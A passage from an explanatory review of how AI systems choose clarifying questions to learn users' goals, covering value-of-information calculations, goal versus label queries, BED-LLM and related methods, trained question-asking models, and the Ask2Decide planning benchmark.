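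Suppose that on the shared drive f is 0 when two goals call for the same treatment of the drafts and −1 when they don't. Two randomly drawn goals disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the expected agreement is −0.18 before asking. The question about sorting leaves it at −0.18, while the question about the drafts raises it to 0. If f is instead minus the loss from acting on one goal when the other is true, the question about the drafts improves the score by 5.4, compared with a value of information of 5. The figures differ because the score assumes the assistant acts on a randomly drawn goal, while the value of information assumes it chooses the best action.

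Ellis and colleagues ran three experiments in which the system learned from one kind of case and then had to judge another:

- In a synthetic test, each case had 15 features, and ten of them followed a different distribution in the new cases.
- A simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and the resulting reward function then had to work for a different make of arm.
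- In a text task, the system learned about writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and had to judge comments on a philosophy forum.

In all three tasks, their method did better than selecting questions by information gain about the parameters, but simulated users supplied the answers. The text task used real comments but scored them with randomly generated preferences.

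In the text experiment, an f based on one measure of agreement unexpectedly did better on a second measure than the f designed for that second measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the questions were chosen greedily.

These methods were built mainly for reward functions with few parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends active questioning to neural networks. The method trains the network on some initial answers, records how the parameters change during training, and finds a few directions that capture most of the change. It then tracks uncertainty only along those directions and updates it after each answer. This requires much less computation, but the directions may miss differences between goals that the initial answers did not reveal.

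A behavioural criterion can also miss important differences between goals if it is applied only to familiar cases. In the original tank photographs, "tank" and "bright picture" lead to the same labels, so a method that ignores differences with no effect on the labels would treat them as one goal. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method aims at a good policy in a single environment and may not be the best way to learn a reward function that generalises. Wilde and colleagues found that errors in the learned behaviour predicted errors in new driving scenarios well, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.28 for errors in the parameters. In the task with 18 areas, however, neither kind of error predicted performance on new routes, because each route revealed preferences about only some of the areas. A system that ignores differences with no effect on behaviour therefore needs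 a good estimate of the situations in which it will have to act.

### When labels are enough

Whether to ask for labels or about the goal depends on how often the rival goals disagree, both on the cases available for labelling and on those that will come up later. Suppose a learner gives probability 0.9 to the goal "bright picture" and 0.1 to "tank", and will classify 1,000 future pictures with a loss of 1 per mistake. If the two goals disagree on a share δ of those pictures, acting on "bright picture" has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 × δ = 100δ.

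A correct answer to a goal query removes this loss, but a random label removes it only if the goals imply different labels for that picture. If a share α of the available pictures meet this condition, a random label reduces the expected loss by 100αδ, so it takes at least 1/α labels to match one goal query.

| Situation | α | δ | Value of one goal query | Value of ten random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
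| Future pictures resemble the pool | 20% | 20% | 20 | 17.9 |
| Future pictures differ from the pool | 0.1% | 50% | 50 | 0.5 |
| The goals agree on every future picture | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first situation, labels are enough. A developer needs them anyway to teach the classifier what a camouflaged tank looks like, and ten labels will probably expose the wrong goal. Labels matter less if the user notices and corrects each mistake, because the first mistake then reveals the goal, and the expected loss without asking anything is only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

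In the second situation, labels from the pool are almost useless for finding the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally defines this kind of change, in which situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy are rare in training but make up most of deployment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the extreme case goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere. It proves that training in such an environment may leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal. More labels from the same environment would not help, since each would fit both goals.

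The system itself can also cause future cases to differ from the pool of cases available for labelling. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks as American ones after learning about the classifier. Statistical guarantees for label queries usually assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the pool, so they no longer apply after such a change.

Goal queries can also be worthwhile when the goals rarely disagree but a mistake would be serious. If the goals disagree on only one of the 1,000 future pictures, but a mistake on that picture has a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is still 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. On the shared drive, an assistant could ask whether to keep each of 200 ordinary files and learn nothing about the one folder of drafts that a colleague needs.

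In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data analysis, an agent had to build a model to predict demand for shared bicycles, but the instructions did not make clear which quantity to predict. The agent chose a plausible one and scored 0.692, compared with 0.937 when the instructions were complete. When it could ask for clarification and learned the intended target, its score returned to 0.937, an improvement that more data about the wrong quantity would not have produced.

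Neither kind of question helps if the answer would not improve the outcome. Asking about the shared drive's general sorting order is therefore no more useful than asking how to file one document.

### Open questions, yes-or-no questions and examples

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) compared different forms of question in a study of 388 people. GPT-4 questioned each participant for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new cases. The study covered three topics: which online articles participants would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of characters look like valid email addresses.

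The model could invent an example for the participant to label, ask a yes-or-no question such as whether the person enjoys articles about health, or ask an open question about hobbies and the reasons for them. Li and colleagues called this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences without answering any questions. For the articles, two further groups labelled real examples, which the researchers chose either at random or to cover a wide range of topics.

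Open questions led to more accurate predictions than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and did about as well for the moral question. They also did better than both methods of labelling real articles. These results use a measure that rewards learning quickly. After the full five minutes, the differences were generally smaller and often not statistically significant, so good questions mainly made learning faster.

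For email addresses, only questions about invented examples gave significantly better predictions than asking nothing, so the results do not show that open questions are always best. People can probably describe the subjects they like to read about more easily than the rules they use to judge an unusual email address. Participants tended to find labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a description.

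Each group had only 19 to 31 people. The experiment also compares forms of question more directly than ways of choosing them, because the researchers told the model to ask the most informative question but didn't have it calculate a design criterion. In one transcript, a participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction and the model kept returning to the subject. Ten turns later, the participant asked to talk about running, and the model asked how running could build resilience in an emergency.

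On average, participants who had talked to the model answered the test cases similarly to those who had only written a description. This eases the worry that questions might change what people want, at least for short conversations about these subjects, though an average can hide changes in individuals.

### A test case can be the best goal query

A system can ask about the goal by showing the user a well-chosen case. If people judge particular cases better than they describe what they want, that is a good reason to avoid abstract questions, but not to prefer label queries to goal queries. Mindermann and colleagues take this view of people's judgment when asking about reward functions. They design each question so that Alice can answer it by looking at the behaviour a reward function would produce, without thinking about numerical weights. Arbital also suggests using cases for the tank network,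 which could ask in words which category the user meant or, if pictures are easier, generate some that distinguish the possibilities.

Suppose two goals are equally likely, and a user describes the right one 80% of the time but labels a test case correctly 95% of the time. If the two goals imply different labels for the test case, asking for its label provides 0.71 bits of information about the goal, while asking the user to describe the goal provides 0.28 bits. A system that can build such a test case should ask about it, unless the case takes much longer to examine.

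A single label can be consistent with several goals. If the user says "yes" to a tank on a cloudy day, the system can rule out brightness as the goal, but the user might want all military vehicles, or anything made of metal. Asking about the goal directly could settle this in one step, and it lets the user mention a goal the system had not considered.

Cases that differ in many ways are also hard to judge. Mindermann and colleagues point out that the user may struggle to say which option is better overall when some differences favour one and some favour the other. So they also tried asking about a few features at a time, with everything else fixed. Similarly, the picture of a cloudy tank works well because it separates the two features that always went together in training.

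*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combines a test case with a general explanation. The robot in the test case first learns from a person's demonstrations. People giving demonstrations tend to attend to some features and neglect others. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but not attend to how close it comes to people. The robot uses a method from the group's earlier work to sort the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those irrelevant to the task.

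The robot then keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features, discards what it had inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. When it chooses comparisons by information gain from these revised beliefs, it automatically favours pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features. It also tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on these when comparing the movements.

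In simulations, the revised beliefs improved on standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the revised beliefs and the explanations each helped the robot learn the reward more accurately, and combining them helped more. These results are some of the most direct evidence that a system should use the information it already has about gaps in its instructions to decide what to ask, and should tell the person what the question is about.

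The method depends heavily on sorting the features correctly. When the robot gives an explanation, it assumes the person ignores every feature it didn't mention, so it learns nothing about those features from the answer. If it has wrongly classified the distance to people as irrelevant, and a person picks the safer movement because it stays farther from people, that choice will not correct the mistake.

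## Computing good questions with language models

The shared-drive example came with a list of possible goals and a probability for each answer. An ordinary conversation doesn't, but a language model can list things the user might want. It can also play a user who wants one of them and give a probability for each reply. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) combines these two abilities in a general method for choosing questions.

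### One turn of BED-LLM

The main test is the game Twenty Questions. One player thinks of an animal, a celebrity or a thing, and the other tries to identify it with up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Suppose the system is looking for a celebrity and already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century. Its next turn has five steps:

1. **Sample hypotheses.** The system prompts the language model for a varied list of people who fit every answer so far, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. It aims for at least 15 names and keeps those from the previous turn that still fit.
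2. **Discard contradictions.** For each person and each earlier question, the system uses the model to estimate how likely the answer it received would be if that person were the target. If any of these probabilities is below 0.2, it removes the person. Everyone left gets the same probability.
3. **Propose questions.** The model sees the remaining names and writes 15 questions meant to divide them into roughly equal groups.
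4. **Estimate the gain.** For every person and question, the system reads the probability of each answer from the model's output. From these it calculates the expected information gain, which is the predictive entropy minus the answer noise.
5. **Ask and update.** The system asks the question with the highest score and adds the answer to the history.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate step 4 with the following figures, in bits.

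| Question | Predictive entropy | Answer noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the question about metal is almost as hard to predict as the answer to "European?". But even if the system knew that the man was Barack Obama, it could hardly predict which kind of metal he prefers, so the answer would do little to identify him.

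With 15 people and 15 questions, step 4 needs 225 sets of answer probabilities. A short list of people seems to be enough. In one game, the ranking of five candidate questions was the same with 10 hypotheses as with 85, although the estimated gains were still changing.

The first two steps only approximate Bayes' rule, and the approximation would be rough in the shared drive example. If the model listed the four goals, equal weights would put the chance that someone needs the drafts at 50% instead of 10%. Asking about the drafts would then appear to gain 1 bit, as much as asking about sorting.

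The cut-off in step 2 can also permanently remove goals that are still possible. Suppose a user who is wrong 10% of the time says that nobody needs the drafts. If a colleague does need them, the probability of this reply is 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, so the system removes both goals in which someone needs the drafts. Bayes' rule would have left those goals with a combined probability of about 1.2%. The system can't restore them later, because it checks every new hypothesis against the whole conversation.

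### Why not ask the model what it believes?

A simpler system would put the conversation in the prompt, ask the model many times who the target is, and treat the frequency of each name as its probability. Choudhury and colleagues found two faults in probabilities estimated this way.

Language models' guesses about the target have two faults. First, they contradict earlier answers. In one game, the answers had established that the target was a man associated with civil rights, yet GPT-4o-mini's 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Second, the guesses are overconfident. Of 200 independent guesses drawn at one point in another game, most were of the same few people, notably Vincent van Gogh, although many others fitted the answers. Both faults became worse as the conversation went on.

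Choudhury and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, good questions produce answers about different things, which makes the answers hard to combine. Second, examples in a prompt may help a model mainly by triggering what it learned about a task in training, but a particular user's wishes were never in the training data.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that a model's own probabilities are a poor guide. Its system also samples hypotheses and discards those that contradict earlier answers. The system's questions were much less useful when it weighted the remaining hypotheses by the model's probabilities than when it weighted them equally.

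A related choice is whether to compute expected information gain from the entropy of the goal or from the entropy of the answer. The two forms are equal when both come from a single joint distribution, but a language model doesn't supply one. The probability it gives to a person and an answer together depends on whether it names the person first and then answers a question about them, or answers first and then names a person who fits.

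BED-LLM therefore relies on the model's probabilities for answers rather than those for hypotheses. The probabilities for a yes-or-no answer are easy to read and reasonably meaningful. A hypothesis might be any of thousands of names, or a paragraph about someone's taste in films. The same taste can be described in many ways, so the entropy of the paragraph partly measures variety in wording. For the same reason, BED-LLM allows only questions with a fixed set of answers. If the answers were free text and the goal was one of a few options, Choudhury and colleagues would generally favour measuring uncertainty over the goal.

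In games of Twenty Questions where GPT-4o had to identify an animal, the alternative of measuring uncertainty over hypotheses lowered the success rate from 93% to 70%. It was also much slower, taking about 41 hours to play 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with two and a half hours for BED-LLM.

### How much the calculation helps

The researchers used 100 targets in each of three categories. They gave the target to a separate copy of the model, which answered the questions, and gave the questioner only the category. The table shows the percentage of games in which GPT-4o had the right answer by the end.

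| How the system chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model for the next question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompting it to reason first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Letting the model pick from BED-LLM's candidates | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Predictive entropy | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Full information gain (BED-LLM) | 93 | 86 | 64 |
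| Full information gain, unfiltered beliefs | 25 | 52 | 19 |

For animals, most of the improvement comes from keeping an explicit list of hypotheses that fit the answers. Choosing the question that splits this list most evenly already reaches 83%. Subtracting answer noise gives a further gain, from 88% to 93%, but with only 100 targets this could be chance.

For celebrities, subtracting the noise adds 22 points, well beyond what chance would explain. This is likely because many questions about people have debatable or unknown answers, while a question such as whether an animal lays eggs has a settled one. An assistant's questions about someone's wishes are probably more like the questions about celebrities.

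In the bottom row, where beliefs were unfiltered, the full calculation did worse than simple prompting on animals and things. An elaborate score can therefore be worse than no score when it is based on bad hypotheses.

BED-LLM had the highest success rate with all six models in all three categories, and beat prompting by an average of 37 points. It also kept its advantage when a different model answered the questions.

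A second test was closer to what an assistant does. The researchers took the film ratings of 200 people from the MovieLens dataset and had OpenAI's o3 model describe each person's taste in a paragraph. A language model then played each person. The system asked five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific answers and "none of the above", and recommended ten films. The model playing the person scored each film from 1 to 5.

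BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those based on prompting or predictive entropy, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families. Prompting came closer to BED-LLM than it had in Twenty Questions, and predictive entropy did no better than prompting. A model assigned the scores by judging how well the films matched a written profile, so they don't directly measure whether a person would enjoy the films.

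### Other sources of hypotheses and answers

Several related systems make different assumptions about what the user might want and how reliably the user answers. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model with a statistical model of preferences in a system called OPEN. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the game Battleship. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) plans several turns ahead.

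| System | Hypotheses | Answers | Questions considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobalczyk and colleagues | Solutions sampled from the model | Always correct | Five |
| Handa and colleagues | Weights on ten features | Noisy, following the Bradley–Terry model | Every comparison of two pairs of features |
| Grand and colleagues | Boards sampled by a purpose-built program | Wrong 10% of the time | Up to ten |
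| Arnould and colleagues | A fixed list | Noisy | Three, with a two-step lookahead |

If answers are always correct, there is no noise to subtract, and the best question is the one that divides the sampled solutions most evenly. This assumption works well for computer code. Kobalczyk and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a function that searches for an item in a list. A model might write four different programs:

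- one returns true or false;
- one returns the item's position, or an empty value if the item is missing;
- one returns the position, but crashes if the item is missing;
- one returns a list of every position where the item occurs.

The system can show the user a sample input and ask what the output should be. If the input is a search for the number 3 in the list 3, 1, 3, the four programs give three different outputs, because the second and third both return the first position. If the programs are equally likely, the user's answer provides 1.5 bits of information. A search for 5 in the same list gives four different outputs, so the answer would provide 2 bits and identify the right program. Asking only whether the program should return an empty value would provide 0.81 bits.

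In tests on two sets of programming problems, questions chosen this way led to more accurate code than questions the model wrote without the calculation. A reference program supplied the answers, so they were always correct. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people make mistakes or say "I don't know", but leave this out of their model for simplicity.

OPEN supplies the feature vectors that plain-English questions lack. For news articles, GPT-4 suggests ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. OPEN treats a reader's preferences as unknown weights on these features, with more prior uncertainty about the important ones. Each question compares two kinds of article, and each kind has two of the ten features. The ten features form 45 pairs and so 990 possible comparisons, few enough to score them all by expected information gain. GPT-4 then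 puts the best comparison into words and invents an example article for each side.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on about 40 people per condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. OPEN's comparisons led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 chose. The statistical model also made better predictions than GPT-4 from the same answers, which is another sign that language models are poor at updating on what a user tells them.

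However, open-ended questions from GPT-4, chosen without any calculation, did far better than either kind of comparison. A reader who writes a sentence in their own words can give much more information than one who chooses between two options, and can mention a feature that isn't among the ten. The form of a question can therefore matter more than choosing the best question of that form.

### Using the answers

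In the Battleship study, one player, the Captain, tries to sink hidden ships on an eight-by-eight board and may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and take up to 40 shots. The other player, the Spotter, can see the board and answers. A language model translates each question into a short program, and the system runs this program on many sampled boards to find the share p on which the answer is "yes". If the Spotter is wrong with probability ε, the gain is

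gain = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer whose probability of "yes" is x. With ε = 0.1, the best possible question has p = 0.5 and gains 0.531 bits. A question with p = 0.1 gains 0.211, the same as the question about the drafts when the user is wrong 10% of the time.

Grand and colleagues added three calculations to the language model. The first picks the question with the highest gain. The second picks the shot most likely to hit a ship, based on the sampled boards weighted by their probability. The third decides whether to ask or shoot by comparing the chance of a hit now with the expected chance after the best question, discounted by 5%. This is a simple value-of-information rule in which the payoff is a hit.

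Far more informative questions alone raised the targeting scores of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently because these models couldn't turn the answers into good shots. With all three calculations, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76. Its win rate against the 42 human participants, based on results on the same boards, rose from 8% to 82%. It also beat GPT-5 67% of the time at about 1% of the cost.

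Arnould and colleagues found a similar weakness. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on Twenty Questions with 111 common targets and on a detective game in which the system questions five suspects to find a murderer. Compared with prompting, CA-BED raised the success rate from 58% to 83% in Twenty Questions and from 28% to 46% in the detective game.

They then asked a separate reasoning model to name the murderer from the transcripts. It succeeded on 95% of the transcripts produced by prompting and 43% of those produced by CA-BED. Part of the difference may arise because prompting produces direct guesses more often, and a correct guess leaves a confirmed answer in the transcript. Even so, the prompted model often failed to solve the case after collecting enough information to do so.

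CA-BED's gain in Twenty Questions seems to come mainly from tolerating unexpected answers. An earlier method, Uncertainty of Thoughts, removes every hypothesis that an answer contradicts, and it solved 60% of the games. CA-BED only reduces a fully contradicted hypothesis to 30% of its weight, relative to one that fits. In the shared drive example, after the user said that nobody needed the drafts, this rule would leave a 3.2% chance that someone did. When the researchers gave the older method the same tolerance and let it stop at 80% confidence, it solved 90% of the games, slightly more than CA-BED.

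In the detective game, where evidence is more ambiguous, CA-BED still led the modified method, 46% to 33%. These results don't measure the benefit of planning ahead, because both methods look two steps ahead.

Letting CA-BED write its own multiple-choice answers also had mixed effects. It shortened games of Twenty Questions from 12.8 turns to 8.8 and raised the success rate to 89%, but in the detective game the success rate fell to 38%. The model often wrote answers that overlapped, so the suspects' replies didn't match exactly one option.

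### Do newer models still need it?

The BED-LLM tests used GPT-4o and other models from 2024, which are old by late 2026. Better models may gain less from the method. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that the advantage of calculating information gain shrank as models became more capable. In Battleship, choosing GPT-5's questions or shots by calculation did not significantly improve its play, which suggests that GPT-5 already does something similar in its own reasoning.

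The 2026 models that have been tested are small, and the results are mixed. In Twenty Questions, CA-BED raised GPT-5.4-nano's success rate from 29% to 82% and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's from 61% to 83%. But in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) ran BED-LLM on a small Gemma 4 model and saw only a modest improvement over letting the model reason. In some categories, BED-LLM did worse than the same model answering without reasoning.

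CA-BED starts with the full list of possible targets, while BED-LLM has to get its hypotheses from the model, and a small model may be unable to supply good ones. The best models of 2026, which none of these studies tested, could probably supply better hypotheses and answer probabilities, but they may also ask good questions without help.

### Training a model to ask

BED-LLM repeats its whole calculation at every turn. In Kriz and colleagues' tests, BED-LLM took about 40 minutes to play a game, while a model they had trained to ask informative questions directly took 39 seconds. Training moves the calculation to before the model is used, with information gain as the reward.

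Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on games of Twenty Questions. From a given point in a game, the model produces eight different continuations. Training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The score has two parts:

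- the expected information gain of the first question, which the system estimates in the same way as BED-LLM, using the model's own hypotheses and answer probabilities;
- the outcome over three turns, with +5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other question.

At first the models rarely guessed, so the first half of training used only the outcome. The training games covered 20 categories, such as fruit and musical instruments, and the tests used animals and plants. The smaller model's success rate more than doubled, while the larger model's rose by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

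The trained models did better than BED-LLM in two of the four comparisons and were 25 to 36 times faster. In one of those comparisons, which used the larger model with animals as the targets, BED-LLM did worse than prompting, which never happened in the original experiments. Hartmann and colleagues reimplemented BED-LLM themselves, so either the code or the choice of model could explain the difference.

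Kriz and colleagues changed the source of the reward. Their method, AR-BED, calculates information gain over a fixed list of 200 animals using answer probabilities from GPT-5, so the reward doesn't depend on probabilities from the model being trained. They also trained the reasoning that the model writes before each question. Reasoning lowered the untrained model's success rate in every category, while training without reasoning gave inconsistent results outside animals. The model trained with reasoning had the best success rate on animals, plants, celebrities and countries, and solved 43% of the animal games.

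The reward averages over every animal on the list and every possible answer. Rewarding the model for the information it gained in a particular game generally worked less well, probably because this reward depends more on luck. This alternative reduced the success rate on animals to 34%, but it did not do worse on celebrities.

A model trained on a narrow fixed list can do poorly on items outside it. Kriz and colleagues trained one model on 100 mammals and another on 100 varied animals. When asked to identify animals in general, the mammal-trained model solved 17% of the games and the other solved 41%. During training on mammals, "Is it a mammal?" had earned no reward because the answer was always yes. The mammal-trained model was also worse at identifying mammals, perhaps because its training covered a narrower range of features.

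Both groups also tested whether the skill transfers to MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before someone answers a multiple-choice medical question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Trained model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 46.7 | 47.6 |
| Hartmann and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 54.1 | 54.2 |
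| Kriz and colleagues, skin diseases | 90.5 | 94.7 |
| Kriz and colleagues, other specialties | 84.8 | 90.2 |

The two sets of results are not comparable. Hartmann and colleagues' models had practised guessing everyday things and had to answer the medical questions themselves. Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model on guessing games about diseases and let GPT-5 give the final answer. The improvements in the last two rows are encouraging but uncertain, because they amount to only four more correct answers out of 95 and five more out of 92. Neither study shows that practice at guessing everyday things makes a model much better at questioning patients.

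Training can also teach a model to plan ahead. Kriz and colleagues built a small diagnosis game with three groups of tests, only one of which is informative for a given patient. Another test identifies the informative group but gives no information about the disease, like the question about last year's settings on the shared drive. A model rewarded only for the next step avoided this test and identified the disease in 30% of cases after five tests. A model rewarded for two steps learned to run it first and reached 75%. In Twenty Questions, where such situations seem less common, the two-step reward added only about 0.017 bits per question over the next three questions.

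### What guessing games leave out

Researchers often use Twenty Questions because a computer can check whether the guess matches the target's name. A request to tidy a shared drive has no single answer to check against, because several different results might satisfy the user. In the film test, which is closer to this situation, the advantage over prompting was smaller and harder to measure.

The player who answers is also unusually reliable. In most of these tests, a language model has the target or a full description of the user in its prompt and answers accurately from it. People are less accurate. In Battleship, human Spotters could see the whole board but answered only 92.5% of the questions correctly.

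Two language models also tend to agree about what words mean, because they learned from much of the same text. If the questioner asks whether an animal is large, it is likely to predict the other model's answer correctly. But a user who says that the old drafts are "not important" may mean something the assistant doesn't expect. BED-LLM's tests with two different models only partly address this problem. When language models played Battleship, GPT-5 answered the questions as the Spotter, so OPEN is the only one of these systems that put its questions to people.

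The games also treat all targets as equally likely and all mistakes as equally bad. Equal weights do little harm when researchers take each target in turn from a list, but real users want some things more often than others, and an assistant that ignores this will waste questions on unlikely wishes. In the games, guessing "zebra" when the answer is "giraffe" is no worse than guessing "tarantula", so a high success rate doesn't show that a system would prioritize questions that prevent more serious mistakes, such as asking about the drafts before the sorting order.

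## Whether and when current agents ask

In a planning problem, a computer can calculate exactly how much each missing fact matters, so researchers can check whether an agent asks about the important ones. *From Questions to Decisions* reports results from Ask2Decide, a benchmark that does this with 43 tasks in areas such as vehicle routing, staff rosters and production. The results, from November 2026, suggest that current models plan much better when they have all the facts than when they have to find out which ones they lack.

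Each task starts with a short request and a set of records. An operator, who plays the overseer, knows a few facts that the records omit or get wrong, such as a truck breakdown that morning. Before submitting a plan, the agent can ask questions and run a solver (an optimization program). The operator answers only questions about a specific thing, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The agent knows that its first plan counts, but it can revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it.

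### Pricing the missing facts

A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible plan and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The benchmark prices a missing fact h by its minimax regret:

regret(h) = minₓ max{loss of plan x if h is false, loss of plan x if h is true}.

The solver finds the safest plan, the one with the smallest worst-case loss across the two cases. That loss is the regret, and it is zero if a single plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

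Unlike value of information, minimax regret needs no probabilities. On the shared drive, with losses measured in utility, the safest plan is to leave the drafts alone, which gives up 10 if they are disposable. Deleting them loses 50 if someone needs them. The regret is therefore 10 for the drafts and 0 for the sorting order, the same ranking as before. But the regret for the drafts would still be 10 if the chance that someone needed them were one in a million, and asking would then be a waste of time.

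A fact can change the outcome without changing the decision. In a task about blending candy, the highest possible profit today is $2,800. With the old price of glucose syrup, the highest profit would be $3,250, but the best blend would be the same, so the company loses the $450 difference whatever it knows. Once the agent knows the other facts, the regret for this price is zero. The price of another ingredient, maltose, does change the best blend, and the regret for that price is 0.093.

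The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. In the dial-a-ride task, the agent plans door-to-door trips for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. The table gives the regret for three of the operator's facts.

| Fact | Agent knows only the records | Agent knows all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
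| No ride may take longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

When a fact only tightens a constraint, its regret is the proportional increase in the total distance of the best plan. If the agent has only the records, requiring vehicle 1 to return by 10:00 increases that distance by 35%. Once the agent knows the other facts, the increase is under 1%, probably because those facts already rule out most plans that keep vehicle 1 out late. The ride limit adds no distance at first, because one of the best plans already satisfies it, but it does add distance once the other facts rule that plan out.

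An agent that scored all its questions only once, at the start, would ask about vehicle 1 and never about the ride limit. Scoring them again after each answer avoids this mistake, because asking about the ride limit becomes valuable as the agent learns the other facts.

The fact about vehicle 2 is a control. It sounds as important as the fact about vehicle 1 but doesn't change the best plan. The benchmark includes 95 such controls, so an agent that asks about everything should uncover them as often as the facts that matter.

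### What the agents found out

The researchers tested four models with a simulated operator, then gave them the same tasks with every fact stated at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts given | Decision-changing facts uncovered | Look-alikes uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
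| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When agents were given all the facts, only 5–28% of their first plans were infeasible, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning. This held even on the easiest tasks, where the agent only had to pick one of six or seven listed plans. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss on these tasks was 0.18 when it had to ask for the facts and zero when it was given them.

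The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that change the plan and 32–41% of the look-alike facts that don't. The operator volunteered some of these facts. Counting only facts that a question was about lowers the rates for GPT-6.1 Sol to 39% and 27%. The preference for useful facts is therefore real but weak, and the figures are imprecise because there was only one run per task.

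On 17 of the largest tasks, the preference for useful facts over look-alikes disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there, more than on any of the smaller sets, yet uncovered 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the look-alikes. The agents already had a solver that could have helped them choose questions. An agent can imagine a possible fact, run the solver with and without it, and ask only if the best plan changes. The researchers suggest such a questioner as a baseline but have not yet tested one.

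Later plans are much weaker evidence of how well an agent asks questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. The other three models started with very different losses and finished between 0.42 and 0.45.

### People leave more out than simulated users do

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model playing the operator from a simple prompt left out the fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans.

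The participants had the facts in front of them and could see a check of each plan, so forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation. They may have typed as little as they could. Their replies averaged 24 characters, and the language model's averaged 35.

The agent's plans differed less between real and simulated users than the users' replies did. With people, 33% of its first plans and 7.6% of its final plans were infeasible, compared with 49% and 6.1% with the default simulated user. The simulated user thus made the agent look worse at asking questions and slightly better at recovering from infeasible first plans.

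The researchers then built a simulated operator that rejects, hints or corrects about as often as the participants did, and used it for the main results above. In 48% of its replies to wrong plans, it left out the fact needed to correct them. In a separate comparison on 24 tasks, this operator led to more optimal final plans than the default operator but also to a higher average loss. With both operators, far more first plans failed when the agent had to ask than when it had all the facts.

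These findings matter for most research on clarifying questions, because language models usually play the user. Comparisons based on yes-or-no answers, such as Twenty Questions, are probably the least affected, since a one-word answer leaves little to omit. Results that depend on corrections are most at risk. An assistant may reasonably act first if it expects the user to explain any mistake, but "no, that's wrong" gives it much less information than a simulated user's full explanation. On the shared drive, that reply is enough if there are only two ways to sort the files. With ten ways, it would rule out only one, and asking first might save several rounds of guessing.

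### Asking early or late

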